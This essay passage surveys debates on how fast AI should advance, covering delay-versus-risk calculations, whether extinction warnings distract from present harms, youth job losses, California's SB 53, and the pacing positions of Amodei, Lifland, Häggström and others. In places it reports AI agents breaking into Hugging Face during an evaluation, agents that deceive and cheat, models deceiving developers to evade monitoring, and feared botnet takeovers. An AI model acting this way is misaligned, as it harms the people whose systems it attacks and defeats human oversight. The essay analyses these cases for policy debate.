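A delay also prolongs exposure to other disasters that a safe superintelligence might prevent. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, compared this added risk with the reduction in AI risk that a delay could bring. He guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would carry a 50% existential risk and that researchers would need about 50 years to solve the problem, so each year of delay would lower the risk by one percentage point. Using estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, he put the yearly risk from asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics at 0.003%. If those were the only other dangers, a delay of centuries could be worthwhile.

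New technologies are a better reason to hurry. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other dangers from future technology add up to about 8% this century, and superintelligence might help people handle those dangers if it came first. Spread evenly over the century, though, that is about 0.08 points a year, far less than the one point a year that McAleese expected from safety research. If most of the danger fell within the next decade, the annual risk would nearly equal McAleese's figure. The LEAP forecasts also gave little reason to expect AI to help with these dangers.

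McAleese would prefer to slow other dangerous technologies as well, so that AI could be delayed for longer without leaving people exposed to the risks from those technologies. This would need even more international cooperation than slowing AI alone.

He also assumes that safety research lowers the risk by only one point a year, far less than in Gan's scenario. At the productivity Gan assumed, a year of research at the usual scale would lower a 50% risk to about 22%, a fall of 28 points. Both figures are guesses. Other dangers hardly affect the case for a short delay if research lowers the risk by 28 points a year, but a single new technology such as engineered viruses could reverse that case if the rate is one point.

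## Whether concern about future catastrophe displaces concern about present harms

Some critics think that warnings about an AI catastrophe divert attention, money and lawmakers' time from people whom AI is hurting now. If they are right, the warnings do harm that models of launch dates and pauses leave out. The best experiments suggest that the warnings do little to reduce readers' concern about present harms. There is much less evidence on whether the warnings affect budgets and laws.

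### The argument in 2023

On March 28, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it within three days. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models, and four of the researchers who wrote that paper objected.

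Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied to the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that it "addresses none of the ongoing harms". The harms they named were companies exploiting workers and taking data on a huge scale, a flood of synthetic media, and a few people gaining too much power. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold them responsible for what their products generate. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four who wrote the statement, said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

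Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (summer 2023) argued that doomsday talk could do damage in two ways. It makes countries compete to build an all-powerful machine, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

Other critics worried more about the wrong regulation than about too little regulation. *No, AI probably won't kill us all*, an article in The Conversation, recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested the US government license trusted companies to train AI models. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, called licences "kinda moat", meaning they would protect the leading companies from smaller competitors.

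Both fears are reasonable, but a warning can be true even if a company profits from it. The pause letter does not fit well as an example of talk that serves the industry, since a halt to training anything stronger than GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI, which made GPT-4, before anyone else.

The argument combines two claims. The first is that the catastrophe is "imaginary", as Gebru and colleagues put it, and the second is that attention is limited, so more for one danger means less for another. Anyone who accepts the first claim hardly needs the second, because time spent on an imaginary danger is wasted. The second matters to people who think the danger is real but uncertain. Nature's editorial, quoted in the reply *Big bang, low bar* (2024), ended by asking for discussion of "actual risks" instead, which presupposes the first claim.

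### What has happened to young workers

The harms that critics named in 2023 are hard to add up. Since then, economists have closely studied another possible harm, the loss of young people's first jobs to AI.

The largest American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), used payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier.

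Employment of young people fell mostly because companies hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with the work. Older workers in occupations exposed to AI showed no comparable gap, and employment across all ages rose by about 6%.

It is unclear how much of the gap AI caused. In a related comparison, young people's employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the difference shrank to 9.1 points, with a margin of error that just includes zero. Something other than AI may be hurting graduates' job prospects. But AI is good at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, so this adjustment may also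 remove part of AI's own effect.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis flawed in response to an earlier version of the study. The groups had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. In the summary they published with the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices, and they do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

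French hiring data show a similar pattern. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, a report on research by the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris. That meant about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations. But young people's departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. In *Generative AI* (2026), a post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms using AI intensively and other firms.

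Canadian researchers are more sceptical. A November 2026 Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring (reported in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). An earlier study for the agency, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI, but could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA* also finds little sign of a large effect,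 but some hints that certain people are having more difficulty getting work in the most exposed occupations.

None of these studies finds that AI has destroyed jobs across a whole economy, but their results differ on whether AI explains young people's difficulties. In the United States and France, exposed occupations did much worse than others, while the Canadian decline extended to jobs that AI barely affects. The French headcount result contradicts the American one less than it seems to, because it covers workers of all ages and the American study also found no general job loss.

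The harm to young job-seekers is getting attention. Two central banks, a national statistics agency and a Stanford laboratory are studying it, and the laboratory updates its figures every month. Young job-seekers might still lose out if lawmakers had no time left to help them, but the problem then would be a lack of legislative time rather than a lack of public awareness.

### Do warnings of extinction make people care less?

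In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about awareness in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans in the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions: one group read about AI as an existential threat, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. The fourth group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would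 matter.

The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating. Because the researchers tested dozens of hypotheses, some effects would look significant by chance. The p-values in brackets are adjusted for this, and a value below 0.05 usually counts as significant.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | Not reported | +0.25 (0.01) |
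| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | Not reported | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Immediate harm would matter (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Headlines about extinction made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The headlines did not make them think AI was less capable of causing immediate harm, and in the first experiment participants who read them thought it was more capable of that too. In the third experiment, every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, including the group that had just read about extinction.

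The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. Hoes and Gilardi did not find this fall again in the larger third experiment, where the uncorrected p-value of 0.45 implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. A small distraction effect is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least right after people read a few headlines.

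### Concern is not a budget

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes too far in taking the experiments to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

One limitation of the experiments is that participants could rate every danger highly, whereas money and time for legislative hearings are limited. A foundation that spends a million dollars on preventing engineered pandemics cannot spend the same million on biased hiring software. The experiments also gave everyone in a group the same kind of headline, so they did not test the effect of editors' choices about which stories to print. If articles about extinction replace articles about exploited workers, readers who would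 have sympathized with the workers may never learn about them.

Testing the stronger claim requires knowing what funders and lawmakers would have done without the warnings, which is difficult because interest in every kind of AI risk grew after ChatGPT came out. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that attention to existential risk probably has not reduced attention to current harms. Rising attention to both would fit that conclusion, but present harms might still have received more attention without the warnings.

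Campaigners worried mainly about extinction may also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings centred on extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Shared causes and shared remedies

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that it was a mistake to divide into near-term and long-term camps, and that the connections between the two deserved more attention. For example, research that helps people understand why a system made a decision could expose a biased loan model today and a deceptive AI system later. Regulators who learn to inspect loan models may also be better prepared for deceptive systems.

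Writers on both sides have since made similar arguments. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), take the extinction threat seriously and argue that solving AI's current problems could help prevent it. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* is dismissive of the threat from superintelligence but predicts that work on present concerns will reduce longer-term dangers. It points out that a flawed, unintelligent system connected to nuclear weapons could kill millions.

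The argument works less well for job losses among young workers. AI that can finish a task without help could both replace a junior employee and be harder to control, so the two problems may share a cause, but their remedies are mostly different. Paying firms to train beginners would not help control an advanced system. A pause in training new models might prevent the job losses those models would cause, but it would not stop firms from using the models they already have.

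### A rule that covers some of both

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, shows how far a shared remedy can reach. The law makes developers of the most powerful models report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

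- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes harm.
- Developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

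The third kind fits the shared-remedy argument best. It requires only one injured person, so the same report that benefits the victim of a present accident also warns officials about worse accidents to come. The fourth requires no injury and is mainly useful as a warning.

Most of the harms in the 2023 reply fall outside all four. A company does not have to report that its model learned from artists' work without permission, that its hiring software rejects qualified applicants, or that its customers have stopped recruiting graduates. Nor does it have to report ordinary online fraud, which forecasters expect to keep growing. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. SB 53 therefore gives present victims useful protection only if their injuries resemble a smaller version of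 such a catastrophe.

SB 53 does not seem to have made California less willing to legislate on present harms. A separate law, AB 2013, now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which is close to one of Gebru and colleagues' demands. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which requires safeguards in companion chatbots, including measures against suicidal content. On the same day, he vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. Newsom said the bill was too broad, and it did not compete with SB 53 for money or staff, though a critic could still see the veto as displacement.

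### When the priorities compete

Licensing is a harder case because it could reduce future risks while worsening present harms. Suppose a government allowed only companies with very strong security to train or release the most capable models. Fewer organisations would then hold a model that terrorists could steal or that might escape control. But those few companies would gain power over workers, customers and smaller rivals, which is one of the present harms that Gebru and colleagues listed.

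How someone judges that trade-off depends largely on the probability they assign to catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 10% may see a less competitive market as a minor drawback, while someone who considers the risk imaginary will see only a favour to the leading companies. Better explanations of what the two camps have in common will not remove this disagreement.

SB 53 avoids much of the conflict because it requires developers to file reports rather than get permission. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These limits protect small companies only while dangerous models remain expensive to build. If better methods let a small developer build one with less computing power, lawmakers will have to either leave that model outside the rules or extend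 the rules to companies less able to afford compliance.

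## What commentators recommend and where they part

Commentators on how fast AI should advance rarely publish a mathematical model, but their advice depends on much the same inputs as the economists' calculations. Some want to speed up AI's progress, some want to slow, pause or stop it, and others expect AI to change the world too gradually to justify either hurry or alarm. The debate shifted in September 2026, when the heads of three leading AI companies backed a slowdown or said they were considering one.

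### Speeding up so that fewer people die waiting

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in an October 2023 manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Fortune, 2023), and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". A second Fortune article (2023), published the next day, raised the question of the lives that AI could end, and of whether anyone seriously wanted to slow it down in science and medicine.

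Newton (2026), who runs a company that assembles patients' medical histories, supports the same conclusion with clinical evidence in *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, radiologists working with AI found 29% more breast cancers than standard screening, without more false alarms. In five hospitals that used an AI warning system for sepsis, deaths were 18.7% lower among patients whose warning a clinician confirmed within three hours. The sepsis result is weaker evidence because quick responses weren't randomly assigned, and clinicians who respond quickly may also give better care in other ways.

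Neither tool is a frontier model, and Newton asks anyone who wants to slow only frontier models to say so and exempt medicine. Amodei's proposals apply only to frontier models. The clinical evidence is therefore a good argument against restricting all AI, which few people now propose, but it has little bearing on frontier models, the ones in dispute.

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) defends frontier models. Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. He expects general-purpose AI agents to improve health far more than specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because new treatments depend on whole industries. More spending on medical research in 1925, for example, would not have produced MRI scanners, which also required large plants for liquefying helium. Barnett thinks the abilities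 that make agents useful also make them dangerous, so developers cannot remove the danger without losing some of the benefit.

Barnett doesn't oppose every delay. He would accept a year's delay to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to lower it by one. Both judgements fit the threshold of about 0.8 percentage points for each year of delay, which counts only people alive now. (Barnett puts the deaths during a decade's delay at nearly a billion, but at today's rate there would be about 620 million.)

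He opposes delay because he thinks the risk is very low and waiting would hardly lower it. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer as people used them and fixed what went wrong, and he expects AI to do the same. A reader who broadly agreed with him estimated the chance of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million.

Barnett also cited the good behaviour of current models, but that evidence looks weaker now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, six months after he wrote. The blogger titotal raised a better objection, accepting that people adapt to a technology as it spreads but pointing out that they find this harder when it changes very quickly. Learning from use is a good argument against a total halt but a poor one for going faster, because each model would be replaced before people had found its faults.

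Another reader, Charlie Guthmann, questioned the benefits. Guthmann argued that even if AI could invent drugs instantly in 2030, approval would take at least about seven years, so treatment would not change greatly until the early 2040s. Guthmann added that Barnett could not call the long-run harms unknowable and then treat the benefits as guaranteed.

Barnett also rejects the argument from future generations in *Astronomical Waste*. AI systems that killed everyone could go on to build their own civilisation, whereas an asteroid that did so might leave no intelligent life. Preventing an AI takeover might also only delay people's loss of control. David Denkenberger replied that even a small chance of keeping control permanently matters enormously if a future led by humans would be better. Barnett's argument therefore holds only if people have virtually no chance of keeping control permanently,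 or if a future belonging to AI would be about as good.

### Gradual benefits and gradual dangers

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a different reason not to slow AI down. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They consider a catastrophic loss of control the most speculative of AI's risks. They want governments to make society better at withstanding accidents and misuse, rather than restrict who can build advanced AI.

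The economic evidence so far fits this view fairly well, since Federal Reserve economists found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Some AI researchers also doubt that faster engineering will lead to superintelligence. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to train AI on large numbers of chips. Lambert expects this to make experiments much easier without dramatically changing the nature of the models.

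A shortage of computing power could also slow progress. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, says in ABC7 San Francisco's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) that demand for chips and data centers exceeds supply. He doubts that the leading companies have the resources to build a dramatically better model, and he has not yet seen a compelling argument for how AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

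Recent evidence from inside Anthropic, however, suggests that AI is already greatly speeding up AI research. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", defined as AI making progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from an investigation by her colleagues at METR that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

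Lambert could accept the first finding and reject the extrapolation, because research can speed up for a while and then run into a different obstacle. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes between what people who expect superintelligence soon claim about the direction of AI and what they claim about its speed and scale. Someone can agree that AI will automate much of AI research and still doubt that this will transform the world within a few years.

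Slow adoption gives less protection against accidents than it seems to. If a hospital takes ten years to adopt a new system, its patients wait ten years for the benefit. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, before any customer had adopted them. If the most dangerous systems can do harm from inside the company that builds them, the benefits could arrive as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, while a catastrophe could happen much sooner.

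### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

Amodei thinks slowing AI made little sense when campaigners proposed it in 2023, because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He says that studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he believed researchers could learn a great deal from current models about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

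The matter had become urgent for him because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face break-in had shown that a large group of agents could go wrong together. He worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

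His comparison with bacteria also raises a doubt about his plan. If studying 2023 models would have taught researchers little about 2026 models, studying 2026 models may teach them little about superintelligence. He can answer that today's agents already deceive, cheat and cooperate, which are the behaviours researchers need to study. But he doesn't estimate how much of that knowledge would carry over to superintelligence.

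The September essay sets out three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the access of an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second needs government help, partly because competition law restricts what rivals can agree on.

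Other company heads responded favourably. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026), and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down. Altman also publicly acknowledged that AI could go "very badly", ABC7 San Francisco reported. None of these remarks committed a company to a particular delay.

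Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, argues that people who want rapid progress should support pacing too, adapting an old saying to "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Nuclear power shows how an accident can hold back a technology. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany decided to close all its reactors. If a serious AI disaster led to similar bans, a few months spent preventing it could bring the benefits sooner. This argument should appeal even to someone who cares only about cures, provided that pacing makes such a disaster less likely.

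### Is the risk a matter of choice?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the chance of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed, and believes the right choices can make the risks "very small".

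This is a fair criticism of Jones's stopping model, which leaves out safety work. Bostrom's and Gan's calculations include it, but they need a figure for how quickly that work lowers the risk, and Amodei gives none.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the danger much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that good practice and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. The objection is strong because a risk can depend on people's choices and still be high even if they make the best ones.

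Amodei's belief in careful choices also supports Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top". The company tries to show that safe practices are compatible with commercial success, so that rivals will copy them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that rivals then race toward superintelligence as well as better practices, and that Anthropic could set a good example from second place.

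Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first, he expects great benefits, and he thinks people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

RogerDearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), used illustrative numbers to make the case against stopping alone. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic builds superintelligence first, and 60% if a less careful rival does. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, staying in the race gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, while leaving gives 60%. But if Anthropic's presence makes everyone hurry, and this lowers the 80% and 60% to 70% and 50%, staying also gives 60%. Whether Amodei's strategy helps therefore depends on how much his company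 speeds up its rivals, which nobody has measured.

### How much time the voluntary measures would buy

Anthropic's main new commitment is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, and let a government agency extend it. The aim is to prevent a fast cycle in which each model builds the next without people understanding the result.

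Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects on two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

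| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. A company can also keep improving its methods with older models while it waits, which limits how much time any such rule can gain.

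Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because the delay may take away a large part of Anthropic's lead and still have almost no effect on when dangerous AI arrives.

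Even small delays could be worthwhile. If every company waited a month, at most about 5 million people, or 0.065% of those alive, would die whom superintelligence might have saved. Gan assumed that a month of safety research removes about 8% of the remaining danger. At that rate, a month's delay is worthwhile if the total risk of extinction is above about 0.8%. If research is only a tenth as productive, the threshold rises to about 8%.

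Pacing is also hard to turn into law. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks governments will try it before long but writes that "no one knows what that means" in practice. This lets opponents attack rules that nobody has proposed and supporters promise benefits that no actual rule would produce.

### What company heads stand to gain

Amodei published the November essay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. The share price had fallen below its initial $83 the week before, but rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic had also called for the option of a pause in June, days after filing confidentially to sell shares, as Scientific American noted.

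Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Karpf concludes that the industry should not set its own pace. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks the proposal to slow down may be sincere, but that a slower pace would also help the leading companies strategically.

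In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects the stronger charge that AI companies invented the danger to raise their share prices or keep out competitors. He points out that many leaders of these companies gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

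Alexander offers good evidence against a plot, but a sincere person can still prefer the remedy that least harms their own interests. Amodei has more to lose from a halt than from a 14-day wait, which gives readers a reason to check his judgement that a pause is undesirable. People on the other side have interests too. Andreessen invests in technology companies, and restrictions on AI could hurt Barnett's and Newton's businesses. Lifland's estimate of a two- or three-day delay is a better test of Anthropic's offer than guesses about motives, because critics can examine the model behind it.

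### Pausing first and negotiating with China

Lifland welcomes the November essay as a step in the right direction and supports most of its proposals, including risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, but he disagrees about how much time safety requires. The AI Futures Project does not expect researchers to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would probably need an international agreement.

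Amodei's own figures support part of this argument. In September he hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for alignment research. In November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the United States alone slowed down, it could lose its lead before researchers got the extra time he wanted, unless something also slowed China. This is partly why Amodei wants to keep export controls on advanced chips. He also wants to seek coordination with China.

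Lifland recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the Americans are serious. The two countries would then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China by other means.

The two also disagree about what a government should restrict. Amodei would let it block models that become dangerously capable without matching improvements in safety. Lifland thinks officials should have that power, but expects endless disputes over how to use it, because nobody can yet assess the risks reliably. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which inspectors could enforce without deciding whether a model is safe.

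Leicht calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume from a worse position. That is the main danger if the talks fail, since China could use the months of negotiation to catch up. Cheating would also become more dangerous the longer the pause lasted, as in Gan's model. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. But agreeing to report accidents is far easier than letting a rival inspect data centers for years.

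Lifland's fallback plan partly answers this objection. Resuming the race would be less dangerous if researchers had used the pause well, but more dangerous if the two countries were then equally advanced, since neither could slow down near the end without falling behind.

### Stopping even if rivals continue

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They reason that developers cannot specify what goals the AI systems they train will end up with, and that a superintelligence with different goals would have no reason to keep people alive. They want an international ban, with close monitoring of advanced chips.

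If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that launching advanced AI would almost certainly kill everyone, it hardly matters how much the benefits are worth. Even Bostrom's simplest formula, which allows a risk of up to about 97%, would rule out such a launch. Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need to challenge the risk estimate. Amodei argues that careful training and better tools for looking inside models can shape the goals of AI systems. To be persuaded, the pair would need strong evidence that those methods work on systems more intelligent than the people checking them. No such evidence exists yet, but its absence does not establish that disaster is nearly certain.

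Häggström also wants companies to stop. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's September plan was like slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he wrote that 85 would have been more accurate. If there are six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models between the start of rapid self-improvement and the loss of human control, a 14-day wait after each would add only 84 days.

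Häggström acknowledges that even that figure is generous, because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits and that six generations remain. Lifland's estimate of about four weeks allows for continued progress, though it is for a different milestone.

Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days but will not adopt such a wait alone. Häggström's main objection is moral. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or prevent it, whatever competitors do. He supports a proposal called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA).

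The calculation in RogerDearnaley's comment is the best reply, since a careful company that leaves the race may only be replaced by a careless one. Häggström could answer that a leading company's decision to stop would be a powerful warning that might lead governments to act. If stopping raised the chance of a good outcome under the remaining companies from 60% to more than 70%, it would be the safer choice even on the assumptions that favour staying. But his principle does not depend on that calculation, because he holds that a company must not build something likely to kill everyone, even if someone else would.

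### Disagreements about facts and about values

The table shows the inputs that each of the five positions depends on. The first four columns mostly concern facts or forecasts, and the last concerns values.

| Position | Expected benefits | Risk now | What waiting achieves | What rivals do | Who counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up (Barnett) | Enormous, and many people will die before they arrive | Very low | Very little, because AI becomes safer through use | Not central to the argument | Mainly people alive now, and perhaps AI systems |
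| Treat as normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Large, but spread over decades | Low for loss of control | Little, because change is already gradual | Adoption is slow everywhere | Not central to the argument |
| Pace (Amodei) | Enormous, with most major diseases perhaps curable within ten years | Serious, but the right choices can make it very small | A year or two could greatly reduce the risk | Authoritarian states would gain from a halt | Society as a whole, which needs time to deliberate |
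| Pause and negotiate (Lifland) | Not the main dispute | Too high to continue at this pace | Many years could make AI safe | China might accept a deal | Not central to the argument |
| Stop (Häggström) | Too small to justify the gamble | High enough to make extinction likely | A few weeks or months achieve almost nothing | Their behaviour is no excuse for continuing | Everyone at risk, with a right to refuse |

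Barnett and Amodei could agree completely about values and still give opposite advice if their estimates of extinction risk differed. A year's delay meets the threshold if it lowers that risk by about 0.8 percentage points, which is 78% of a 1% risk, 16% of a 5% risk, but only 4% of a 20% risk. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny will therefore reject almost any delay, while someone who puts it at 20% can support a year's delay even if safety research is slow.

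Amodei and Lifland also disagree mostly about facts. Both think that AI could be catastrophic and that more time would help. They differ on whether a year or two is enough, and on whether China would use an American pause to negotiate or to overtake the United States.

People's views on who counts divide less neatly than the table suggests. Barnett gives little weight to the far future mainly because he thinks nobody can predict how today's choices will affect it, which is a factual claim. But he also makes a value judgement when he treats a future run by AI as a possible substitute for a human one. Someone who cares about humanity's survival for its own sake would reject that substitute, however happy the AI systems were.

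Häggström and Amodei disagree about both facts and values. Häggström thinks Amodei's plan would likely lead to extinction, though better evidence that researchers can control advanced AI might change his mind. That evidence would not settle whether it is acceptable for a company to take part in a dangerous race in order to make the race somewhat safer, or to impose even a small risk of death on billions of people who have not agreed to it.
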